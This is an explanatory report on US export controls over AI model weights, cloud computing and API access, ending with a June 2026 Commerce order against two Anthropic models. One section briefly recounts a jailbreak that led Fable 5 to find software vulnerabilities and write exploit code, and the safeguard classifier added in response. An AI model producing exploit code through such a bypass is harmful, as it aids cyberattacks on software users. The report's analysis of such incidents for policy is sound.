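The conditions for foreign data centers were better targeted. The operator was supposed to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country, or for an organization on certain American blacklists. It also had to look more closely at people who had worked for ordinary companies from those countries, and run a program to detect insider threats. These checks are based on a person's ties rather than nationality. They would miss a spy who left the relevant job off his résumé, but would probably catch some people a nationality test would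 miss.

### Duties that BIS can enforce

A developer that puts its model in a badly guarded foreign data center usually breaks no export rule unless the weights are controlled. A weight control would make this a violation as soon as the developer did it without meeting the conditions, even if nobody ever stole the file. BIS would then act against a known company with American assets, which is much easier than finding a hacker in Shanghai.

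The penalties could also be serious for a cloud company that plans to open data centers in several countries. Under the 2025 guidelines, BIS could take away a company's authorization, refuse it export licenses or reduce the number of chips it was allowed to buy.

BIS also gave cloud companies a duty to ask certain customers whether they intended to export the models they trained. Suppose a company from outside the partner countries sets up an American subsidiary, which rents chips in Texas and trains a very large model. The cloud company then hands over the weights, and the subsidiary sends them to its parent. BIS told cloud companies to treat such a customer as a warning sign. A cloud company that helped anyway risked liability for aiding a violation. Here the weights leave the country through an ordinary delivery to a paying customer, the kind of transfer that export licensing was designed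 for.

This reply is much stronger than the one about staff screening because it doesn't require the thief to cooperate. But BIS would have to inspect data centers and punish companies that fall short, and it never tried to do either for weights.

### How much would a ban on foreign hosting help?

A small calculation shows when these replies matter most. **All its figures are invented**, because nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can estimate the real ones with any confidence.

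Suppose a developer keeps its weights at one site in the United States and at *n* sites abroad. Let *h* be the chance that someone steals them from the US site in a given year, and *f* the chance for each foreign site. Assume for now that thefts at different sites are independent.

The home site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *h*, and all the foreign sites do so with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives the chance of no theft anywhere, so the chance of at least one theft is:

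1 − (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the government bans foreign hosting, only the risk at home remains, which is *h*. The ban therefore lowers the total risk by:

(1 − *h*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ)

If four foreign sites each have a 0.05 chance of theft during the year, the chance that at least one loses the weights is about 0.19. The table compares a ban with security conditions that cut the risk at each foreign site from 0.05 to 0.01.

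| Chance of theft at home | Total risk, no control | Total risk, security conditions | Total risk, ban on foreign hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Weight controls reduce risk more when home security is good. The ban lowers the total risk by about 0.15 for the developer with good home security, but by only about 0.07 for the one with poor security. It makes a difference only in years when nobody steals the weights from the home site, because otherwise somebody already has them.

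For the badly defended developer, fixing the home site comes first. If it cut its risk there from 0.6 to 0.2 and kept all four foreign sites open, its total risk would fall from 0.67 to 0.35, more than four times the reduction from the ban. The foreign sites would then account for a large share of the remaining risk.

For the developer with good home security in this example, security conditions provide nearly four-fifths of the benefit of a ban while letting foreign customers keep their nearby data centers. But this assumes that the conditions prevent 80 percent of thefts. Certified data centers do get hacked, and the real figure could be much lower.

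The two rows of the table could also describe one developer facing two kinds of thief. A leading intelligence service may have a good chance of getting into the home site, so closing foreign sites would do little to stop it. A criminal gang might have almost no chance at the home site and look for the worst-guarded copy abroad. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report, argues that making a dangerous capability more expensive to acquire changes the decisions of actors who find it barely worth the cost. A gang or terrorist group is more likely to be in that position than a major state. Keeping the weights from a terrorist group is still useful after a state has stolen them, as long as the state doesn't pass them on.

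### When one attack opens several sites

The assumption that thefts are independent is probably wrong. A developer is likely to run much the same software at every site and may manage all the sites from the same administrator accounts. A single flaw or stolen password could then expose every copy.

If the risk stays at 0.2 for the home site and 0.05 for each foreign site, but 0.04 of each figure comes from an attack that works everywhere, the benefit of the ban drops from about 0.15 to about 0.03. With a home risk of 0.6, it drops from about 0.07 to less than 0.02. The benefit shrinks because closing the foreign sites doesn't help against a flaw that the home site shares.

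The foreign sites might instead share a weakness with one another but not with the home site, for example because one local company runs all four. At the extreme, they would all fail together, as if they were a single site. The ban would then lower total risk by 0.04 for the developer with good home security.

A ban could also raise or lower the risk at home. Attackers who can no longer reach a copy in Malaysia may put more effort into the one in Virginia. If this raised the home risk from 0.2 to 0.25, the benefit of the ban would fall to about 0.10. But foreign sites can give intruders a way into the developer's main network. If they had raised the home risk from 0.2 to 0.25, closing them would lower the total risk by about 0.19, more than in the original example.

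With these figures, the ban helps the developer with good home security more than the one with poor security in every case, but the size of the benefit varies widely. For the same developer, it ranges from 0.03 to 0.19, depending on how its sites are connected and how attackers respond. A regulator would need to know a lot about a company's network to judge whether closing a foreign site was worthwhile.

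### What the controls would cost

A ban on foreign hosting would slow service for distant customers. Jakarta is about 16,000 kilometers from Virginia, and light in a glass fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a request and its answer would spend at least 0.16 seconds in transit. Someone waiting ten seconds for a long answer wouldn't notice, but a program that makes 200 requests one after another would lose more than half a minute. Delays are also easy to hear in a spoken conversation.

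Under the 2025 rule the delay could have been much shorter, because American companies could have served Jakarta from Sydney, about 5,500 kilometers away, or from Indonesia itself if they met the security conditions. The rule also put no new restrictions on API access, so foreign customers could have used American models wherever the weights were. The security measures would probably have been the heavier burden, and a small local cloud company could not have spread their cost over many data centers as a large one can.

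BIS thought that American developers might need to build large data centers abroad to stay ahead, but a data center is of little use for serving customers if the developer can't put its weights there. A strict ban on exporting weights would also force developers to find the same chips, land and electricity in the United States.

Weight controls could also make officials and companies feel safer than they are. An auditor can confirm that a data center has guards and no windows, but this doesn't show that it could withstand a year-long operation by a leading intelligence service. Congress might conclude that it had dealt with the theft of weights and lose interest in security at home. In the example above, if neglect caused by a ban raised the home risk from 0.2 to 0.35, the total risk would be the same as without the ban.

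### How long is a model worth guarding?

The value of keeping weights secret also depends on what people can download for free. BIS never controlled published weights, and in January 2025 it judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. For instance, small research groups used them to study AI safety, and small companies used them to build translation tools. BIS also chose not to control closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there would be no reason to steal them.

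By this reasoning, a model is worth guarding only until an open one catches up. Epoch AI, an American research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier. If the gap is six months, only the risk of theft during those months matters. With the invented figures above and the risk spread evenly over the year, a ban would reduce the risk of theft in that period by about 0.09 for the developer with good home security, compared with 0.15 over a full year.

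Even so, a few months can be useful. A model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software is more dangerous before companies have had time to fix those flaws. An open model can also match a closed one on average but lag in the ability that worries the government. BIS said it wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. Since developers keep training new models, there is always a recent one that no open model has matched.

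Sytsma reaches a similar view of export controls in general. They can buy time but may not contain a capability permanently, and they can weaken even if the government leaves them unchanged. He argues that in the long run, governments should focus less on controlling the models and more on whatever else a person needs to do harm with them. For a biological weapon, that might mean the materials and laboratory equipment.

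A weight control might even shorten the delay it is meant to create. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a February 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the 2025 rule covered large models trained abroad on American chips unless their developers published the weights. Countries that were neither close partners of the United States nor under an arms embargo therefore had a reason to favor open models. A company in Brazil, for example, could avoid needing an American license for its own model by posting the weights online.

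## Is using software or chips over a network an export?

Since 2009, BIS has generally held that letting a foreign customer use software or chips over a network is not an export, although other rules may restrict the service. It set out this position in three advisory opinions, letters in which it tells a company how the EAR apply to facts the company has described. BIS issued all three before companies sold access to large AI models.

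### The 2009 opinion on rented computing power

In October 2008 a company asked BIS five questions about cloud computing and about grid computing, in which a customer runs an application on a loose group of computers in different places. The company explained that the provider cannot see what application the customer is running. BIS (2009) answered the following January.

BIS said that providing computing power is not subject to the EAR when the provider transfers no controlled software or technology, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The customer sends data and receives results, while the computers stay where they are. If the provider also sends the customer a controlled program for connecting to the service, that would be an export. Unpublished manuals and consulting on how to use the service would be technology subject to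 the EAR.

The company also asked whether it would be the exporter of data that customers produced on its machines. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States who has the authority to send an item abroad as a principal party to the transaction, meaning one that receives its primary benefit. BIS reasoned that a customer who exports his own results receives that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. But a foreign customer is not in the United States, so he cannot be the exporter either. Unless the provider acts as his agent, the data can apparently leave the country without an exporter as the EAR defines one.

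BIS also answered a question about License Exception APP, which let companies export certain powerful computers without applying for a license. One condition barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the computers, in person or remotely. BIS said this condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, even though the service was outside the EAR. It exempted clouds that spread each job over many machines, because nobody could tell whether a given user had reached a computer covered by the condition.

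So even in 2009, BIS could restrict remote access by attaching a condition to the hardware's export. It took a similar approach to AI chips in November 2026.

### The 2011 and 2014 opinions

Showing controlled technology to a foreign person is normally a deemed export. In 2011 BIS considered whether a cloud provider makes one when a foreign network administrator working in the United States could see controlled technology that a customer has stored on the provider's servers. BIS concluded that the provider does not, because it is not an "exporter".

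Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objects that the deemed-export rule exists to cover people who give a foreigner access to technology without sending anything abroad, so it makes little sense to excuse a provider because it is not an ordinary exporter. BIS might have done better to argue that the customer was responsible because it chose to put the technology on the provider's servers. But that would have raised the question of whether the customer was liable, which the provider had not asked about.

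Schoorl (2012) argued in *Clicking the "Export" Button* that a customer who saves controlled technical data on a foreign server exports it, even if nobody in that country ever opens the file. A BIS official had reportedly confirmed this at a conference in 2010. Customers often did not know which countries their data passed through, so they could not have filled in a license application. BIS solved much of the problem in 2016 by exempting data that stays encrypted from end to end.

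BIS looked at whether the item itself had crossed a border and paid little attention to how much anyone abroad had gained from it. Before 2016, an American engineer could therefore export a blueprint by backing it up to a server in Ireland, while a foreigner could use a powerful American program remotely every day without anyone exporting it.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) responded to a company that asked about online stores whose customers use a program in the cloud instead of downloading it. The company wanted to know whether it needed a license to let certain foreign governments use encryption software this way. BIS said there was no export of software, and so no basis for requiring a license, because the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back.

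Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of Adobe Photoshop. Someone who uses it on an American server can do everything he could do with a copy on his own computer. Under the 2014 opinion, the software is exported only if he receives a copy. Some online services send part of the program to the user's computer to make it run faster, often without his noticing. National Law Review warns that this is a transmission of software under the EAR.

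### Limits of the opinions

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that the three opinions depend on their facts, deal mainly with providers' duties and were not meant to cover every use of the cloud. BIS told the company in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations.

A model's output could still be an export. BIS noted in 2014 that a cloud service might involve an export of technology even when no software leaves the server, but it gave no example. Suppose a customer abroad asks an AI model how to make a controlled jet engine part, and the answer contains unpublished manufacturing details. That text could be controlled technology. The provider would also have a weaker claim than in 2009 that the customer was responsible for the export, because the provider's own model wrote the text. None of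 the three opinions addresses this situation. Most answers should raise no such problem, because they contain nothing technical or only repeat published information, which is outside the EAR.

A second limit applies to the activities of "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone in the United States. In 2009 they needed a license for any service they knew would directly assist with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS applied this rule to cloud services even though it considered the services outside the EAR. The rule now also covers support for military intelligence in China and some other countries. It can apply to an American engineer at a Malaysian data center, even if his employer is Malaysian and none of the equipment is American.

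Treasury sanctions can also bar a service. BIS ended its 2009 opinion by warning the company that it might need a license from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control for some countries or customers. The sanctions on Iran, for example, generally prohibit Americans from supplying services as well as goods, so they can apply even when no software is exported. China is not under a comparable embargo, so an American cloud company can usually serve a firm there unless the Treasury has blocked that firm.

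### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

On May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS (2025) described the statement as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. It listed three activities that might need a license if they helped to train models for companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau:

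- supplying advanced chips to a foreign data center company that will use them for this training
- changing the use of chips that a data center company already has, so that they now do this training
- providing support or any other service for the training as a US person

The license requirement applies only if the supplier, data center or US person knows both that a Chinese company will train a model and that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under this guidance, a Malaysian data center would need a license if it knew that its customer was building a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency, but not if it was helping a Shanghai retailer train a shopping assistant.

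"Knowledge" includes awareness that something is very likely, so a data center can't escape the rule just because nobody told it outright. BIS also warned companies not to "self-blind", for instance by declining to ask a customer about a suspicious contract for fear of the answer. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the guidance, though not a regulation, raises expectations of how carefully companies check their customers.

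Even so, the knowledge requirement leaves a large gap. A company that rents chips to train a general-purpose model may not yet know whether it will sell the model to businesses or to a military, and the data center operator knows even less. If a military-intelligence agency starts using the model a year later, BIS would struggle to show that the operator had known this would happen.

BIS also said it might add foreign companies that train models for these purposes to the Entity List, even if they had not violated the EAR. That threat matters much more to a data center operator that needs more American chips than to a company that expects never to get any.

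### A Shanghai firm rents chips in Malaysia

Suppose an ordinary Shanghai firm with no known military ties rents H100s from a data center in Malaysia. The rental is not an export under the 2009 opinion, and the 2025 guidance did not change that for such a firm. The data center could therefore apparently rent the firm any number of chips.

BIS (2026) said its November rule would keep companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. If the Shanghai firm rents 500 H100s and the data center has no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau, the total is below the license threshold of roughly 750. If it rents 1,000, the data center needs a license. The only exception is for systems that do nothing but rank, filter or recommend products, services or content, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

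Splitting the order may not help. BIS adds up capacity in "linked data centers", which share their workloads, so the firm could not stay below the threshold by training one model on 500 chips at each of two linked sites. BIS also counts access through an intermediary, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). WilmerHale's account suggests the threshold applies to a data center's Chinese customers combined. If so, two unrelated firms with 500 H100s each would put the data center over the limit.

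The rule covers American-owned data centers too. The exemption that lets American companies send their own chips to Malaysia does not let them rent more than the threshold to Chinese firms without a license. Data centers that already do so have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license.

BIS's claim that its October 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals depends on the phrase "for an entity." The rule required a license to send advanced chips to a third country for an entity based in China, and BIS now says this includes chips in a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. National Law Review points out that the rule did not expressly mention computing services. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion therefore have a reasonable complaint, but BIS has told those in violation that they should report themselves.

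The November rule doesn't classify computing power as an item, and it leaves much of the 2009 reasoning intact. BIS still attaches the license requirement to the chips, as it did with the computers exported under APP. But APP's conditions bound companies that had chosen to use a license exception, whereas the new rule can bind a data center that had no part in importing its chips. WilmerHale sees the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 opinion, and notes that BIS had supported RASA, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access.

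### The firm queries an American model

Suppose the same firm sends questions to an American model through an API. This is close to the 2014 case because the software and weights stay on the American server. Under BIS's traditional position, the provider needs no license unless an answer contains controlled technology or one of the rules on weapons, military intelligence or sanctions applies.

Putting the firm on the Entity List would not clearly change this, because the list restricts exports and has little effect if the provider isn't exporting an item. In June 2026, however, BIS took the opposite view of API access in its letter to Anthropic.

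The location of the server may also matter. WilmerHale reads the November rule as applying when a data center's customer is itself allowed to use the chips but uses them to provide AI models to a company in a D:5 country. An American developer that served its models to such a company from Singapore might therefore count toward the data center's threshold, but it could serve them from Virginia without exporting any chips.

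### The firm downloads its own model

After training a model on the rented chips, the Shanghai firm will probably want to move the weights to China. If it trained the model in Malaysia, it can usually do this without an American license. Now that BIS has deleted the Diffusion Rule's provision on foreign-trained models, a license requirement for the chips does not also apply to the weights.

If the firm instead rents its chips in Virginia, the weights are an item in the United States, and sending them to Shanghai is an export. An ordinary firm would still probably not need a license, since unpublished weights are now most likely EAR99, but a military-intelligence agency would. It is unclear who would have to apply, because under the 2009 opinion neither the foreign customer nor the cloud company is the exporter. Even so, the EAR forbid the cloud company to proceed with a transaction if it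 knows that a violation is about to occur.

### The same acts under EU and UK law

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation and the older version that Britain kept after Brexit count "making available" software or technology in electronic form to people abroad as an export. If a company in Frankfurt puts controlled software on its server for customers in Shanghai to download, it is exporting the software. The wording does not settle whether letting customers run a program without downloading it is also an export, so the status of API access is uncertain. Renting out chips in Frankfurt fits the definition poorly, because the chips stay in Germany and the provider need not give the customer any software or technology. Sending a model's weights from Frankfurt to Shanghai is an electronic transfer, and needs a license if the weights are on a control list or intended for weapons of mass destruction or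 certain military uses. The EU and Britain also restrict technical assistance for some of these uses, and these restrictions might cover a cloud provider that knowingly helps a weapons program.

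## What happened when the US applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before it let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night, and Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce's authority to do this is doubtful, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had generally held since 2009 that using software over a network is not an export.

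### From the release to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with much stronger safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests.

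Lutnick's order, an is-informed letter, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Until further notice, it required Anthropic to get a license to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

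Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies in the chip industry, usually about particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered nearly everyone who was not a US citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, who connect from the same kinds of internet addresses as Americans. Many customers also build the API into their own products, so Anthropic may never learn who typed a question. Anthropic had turned both models off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Its older models stayed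 available.

Anthropic's technical staff began meeting with officials almost immediately. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees without a license. Fable 5 remained restricted, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

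Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and fix security risks in the models and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic would also work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The agreement therefore gave Commerce some influence over future models, which its order had never covered. The withdrawal does not prevent Commerce from sending Anthropic a new letter.

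### Two accounts of the trigger

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

An administration official said another company's report of a jailbreak had alarmed the government. Officials sent the letter after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", Rozenshtein reports. Sacks said Anthropic had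 refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic did not mention any earlier request to pause in either public statement. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

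If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have used a model already on sale to get everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The tests also cover only what the researchers achieved in one report, and a more persistent user might have got further with the same method. Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence, so outsiders can't use the government's account to settle the question either.

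Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, and that such assessments were the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says researchers at the same center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the government thought that even very strong safeguards were inadequate for a model this capable.

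The improvement was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events make the suspicion reasonable, but two weeks after the order the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

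### Is a model an item?

The 2025 Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights, but Lutnick's letter named the Mythos and Fable models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, if the models are the controlled item, this is the first time Commerce has treated an AI model as controlled technology.

Commerce could most easily classify a model as software, since the weights and the code that runs them are files on a server. But the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, so Commerce would then lose the part of its order that covered foreigners inside the United States.

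Classifying the model as technology would bring that part back, but the definition of technology also requires another item, which Lutnick never named. The EAR do list "models" among the forms that technology can take. Mayer Brown points out that this wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so whoever wrote it was not thinking of systems like Fable.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the rules altogether, because published software is outside the EAR and the public was already using Fable 5. An apparent weakness of this defense is that Anthropic had published only a service, so nobody outside the company had a copy to pass on. The defense would be stronger if Commerce were right that using the model amounts to receiving it, because Anthropic had then arguably already given the model to anyone who signed up.

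### Is access an export?

Even if a model is an item, Anthropic needs a license only if it exports or releases the model, and an API customer receives only answers. In its three advisory opinions, BIS had found that comparable services involved no export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so briefly seeing an item or having potential access is not necessarily enough. By that test, a conversation with Fable releases very little of its technology.

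Commerce's best reply is probably that people with access to a model can copy some of its ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to compiled programs. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled code, even though a person who has it can run the whole program and, with effort, work out much of the source code. An API user has much less to work with, so it would be odd if the rule covered him.

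This analogy helps only with foreigners in the United States, because sending a compiled program abroad is an ordinary export. For users in other countries, the simpler answer is that no part of the model crosses the border.

Commerce could instead have tried to restrict the models' answers, some of which might themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein gives the example of answers that could enable cyberattacks. Commerce could easily show that these were released, because the user receives the text. But this theory would justify blocking only the controlled answers, and Lutnick's order also stopped a French lawyer from using Fable to summarize a contract. To defend a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block the controlled answers while allowing the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

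The House's passage of RASA in January 2026 also counts against Commerce. The bill would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. This is not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

### A rule about military intelligence, applied to everyone

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which deals with military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can use it when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach such a service or support its work.

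The risk is believable, since any intelligence service would want a model that finds unknown flaws in software. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' abilities give the finding some factual basis. The rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, so Commerce could argue that only a worldwide requirement would stop a Chinese intelligence officer from opening an account through a front company in Singapore or paying a student in Toronto to share hers.

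By that reasoning, though, BIS could impose a worldwide license requirement on almost any useful product sold online, and the list of countries would mean little. Mayer Brown says that using these grounds for a requirement covering every foreign person is "without precedent". Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

Commerce weakened its case on June 26 by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees. If they had posed an unacceptable risk of diversion on June 12, a better filter on Fable would not have reduced that risk. More likely, Commerce wrote the order broadly and narrowed it after it had time to consider who should be covered. An order limited to the listed countries would have fit the rule much better. Anthropic could then have tried to comply by blocking those countries and checking suspicious accounts, without cutting off its American customers.

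### The power over emerging technology

Lutnick's other authority, section 4817 of ECRA, is not limited to particular countries. It covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Paragraph (b)(1) lets Commerce impose interim controls on them, including by informing a company that it needs a license. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

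But section 4817 applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through that process before treating the two models as an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip the process. The question was one of twelve in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models, including open-weight models that anyone could still download, against the same standard.

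Kessler testified in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't have to. He said BIS needs no formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy for an is-informed letter, although they review ordinary license applications. This is a reasonable account of how BIS uses end-use rules such as section 744.22, but it does not answer the members' question about section 4817, which has its own process.

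In November 2018 BIS asked for public comment on whether to treat artificial intelligence, along with many other fields, as an emerging technology. Commerce could say that it began that process then, but a notice about a whole field is a weak basis for restricting two products that did not exist until eight years later.

The letter therefore needed both authorities, although it didn't fit well under either. Section 744.22(b) let Commerce act overnight, but it is aimed at a few foreign services. Section 4817 can support a worldwide control, but only after a process that Commerce apparently had not completed for these models.

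Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items with no permanent entry on the Commerce Control List. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Every developer could see from a published entry which abilities worried the government, and the entry would establish that the model is an item. BIS would still have to show that giving someone access to the model counts as exporting it.

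The Treasury could avoid that problem by using sanctions, which already restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", and a model and its answers might arguably qualify, according to the Harvard Law Review. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic complied with the order and didn't challenge it in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled. Legion, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which its product depended. It also argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos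 5* (2026).

Export control decisions are hard to challenge in court. A company that objects to a federal agency's action normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court overturn a decision for being poorly reasoned, but ECRA exempts most actions taken under it from that act. Legion therefore had to argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order, and judges are usually reluctant to agree when national security is involved. Still, this case was better suited to such a challenge than most, because the argument that access is not an export directly concerns the limits of Commerce's power.

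Legion also argued that Fable was exempt as informational material. That claim is weaker, because the exemption is in the sanctions statute and Lutnick had relied on ECRA.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, before a court could fully rule on whether the order was legal. Courts usually dismiss a case against a withdrawn order as moot, unless the government could easily do the same thing again. Legion could point out that Lutnick had reserved the right to adjust the restrictions, but it would still be asking a judge to rule on an order that no longer had any effect.

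The four House members had asked for answers by June 26, the day Lutnick sent his second letter. On August 3, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) were still asking the administration which legal authorities it would use to restrict AI models, and whether these included export controls on foreigners inside the United States. They also asked how a company could present evidence or appeal. They described only two cases, the order to Anthropic and the limited release of GPT-5.6.

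Kessler told the House committee that the restrictions were a step toward objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). As an interim measure, he pointed to a June 2 executive order under which developers can choose to let the government examine a model up to 30 days before release. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

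A company that takes this warning seriously may agree to a request without waiting for a letter. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request, though OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. An informal request is faster than an order and gives a customer like Legion very little to challenge in court. The senators asked what legal authority supports changes a developer makes to its model under threat of an export control.

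### What the order could stop

The shutdown suggests that R Street Institute goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as ports where inspectors can check serial numbers. Every question to a model like Fable passes through servers the developer uses to run it, so the developer can cut off all its users at once. Anthropic did this in less than seven hours, much faster than BIS could recover a shipment of smuggled chips.

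The same feature made the order blunt, because Anthropic could stop everyone quickly but could not quickly identify the users Commerce had reason to fear. American companies lost a product they were paying for, and organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost it for two weeks. The five senators warned that customers who can't predict such interruptions may turn to Chinese models. They noted that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the shutdown, but the shutdown may not have caused the rise.

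R Street's objection applies much better to stolen weights. Someone who had already copied them could have kept running Mythos 5 throughout those 18 days. Lutnick also set no requirements for how Anthropic guarded the remaining copies.

The ban on access by foreign employees was the only part of the order that might have hindered a thief, and Commerce dropped it for Mythos 5 after two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could also keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

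## How do people in excluded countries use American models?

American law lets developers decide who may use their models through an API, except where sanctions, end-use rules or special orders such as the one Anthropic received in June 2026 apply. Developers exclude some countries in their terms of service. A customer who ignores the terms breaks a contract, and the developer usually closes the account. *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists future US limits on serving China-linked customers as a business risk. That warning would make little sense if export law already imposed such limits.

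Many people in China and Russia use the models anyway, mostly by going through someone in a permitted country.

### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Google publish lists of the countries where they offer their APIs, and China, Russia and Iran are on neither. OpenAI may block an account that uses its API in an unlisted country or offers access to others there. It also blocks customers whose payment method comes from an unlisted country, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

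These lists don't follow export law closely. In June 2026 Google offered its Gemini API in Somalia and Sudan, although both are in Country Group D:5. OpenAI supports Afghanistan, another D:5 country, but Google does not.

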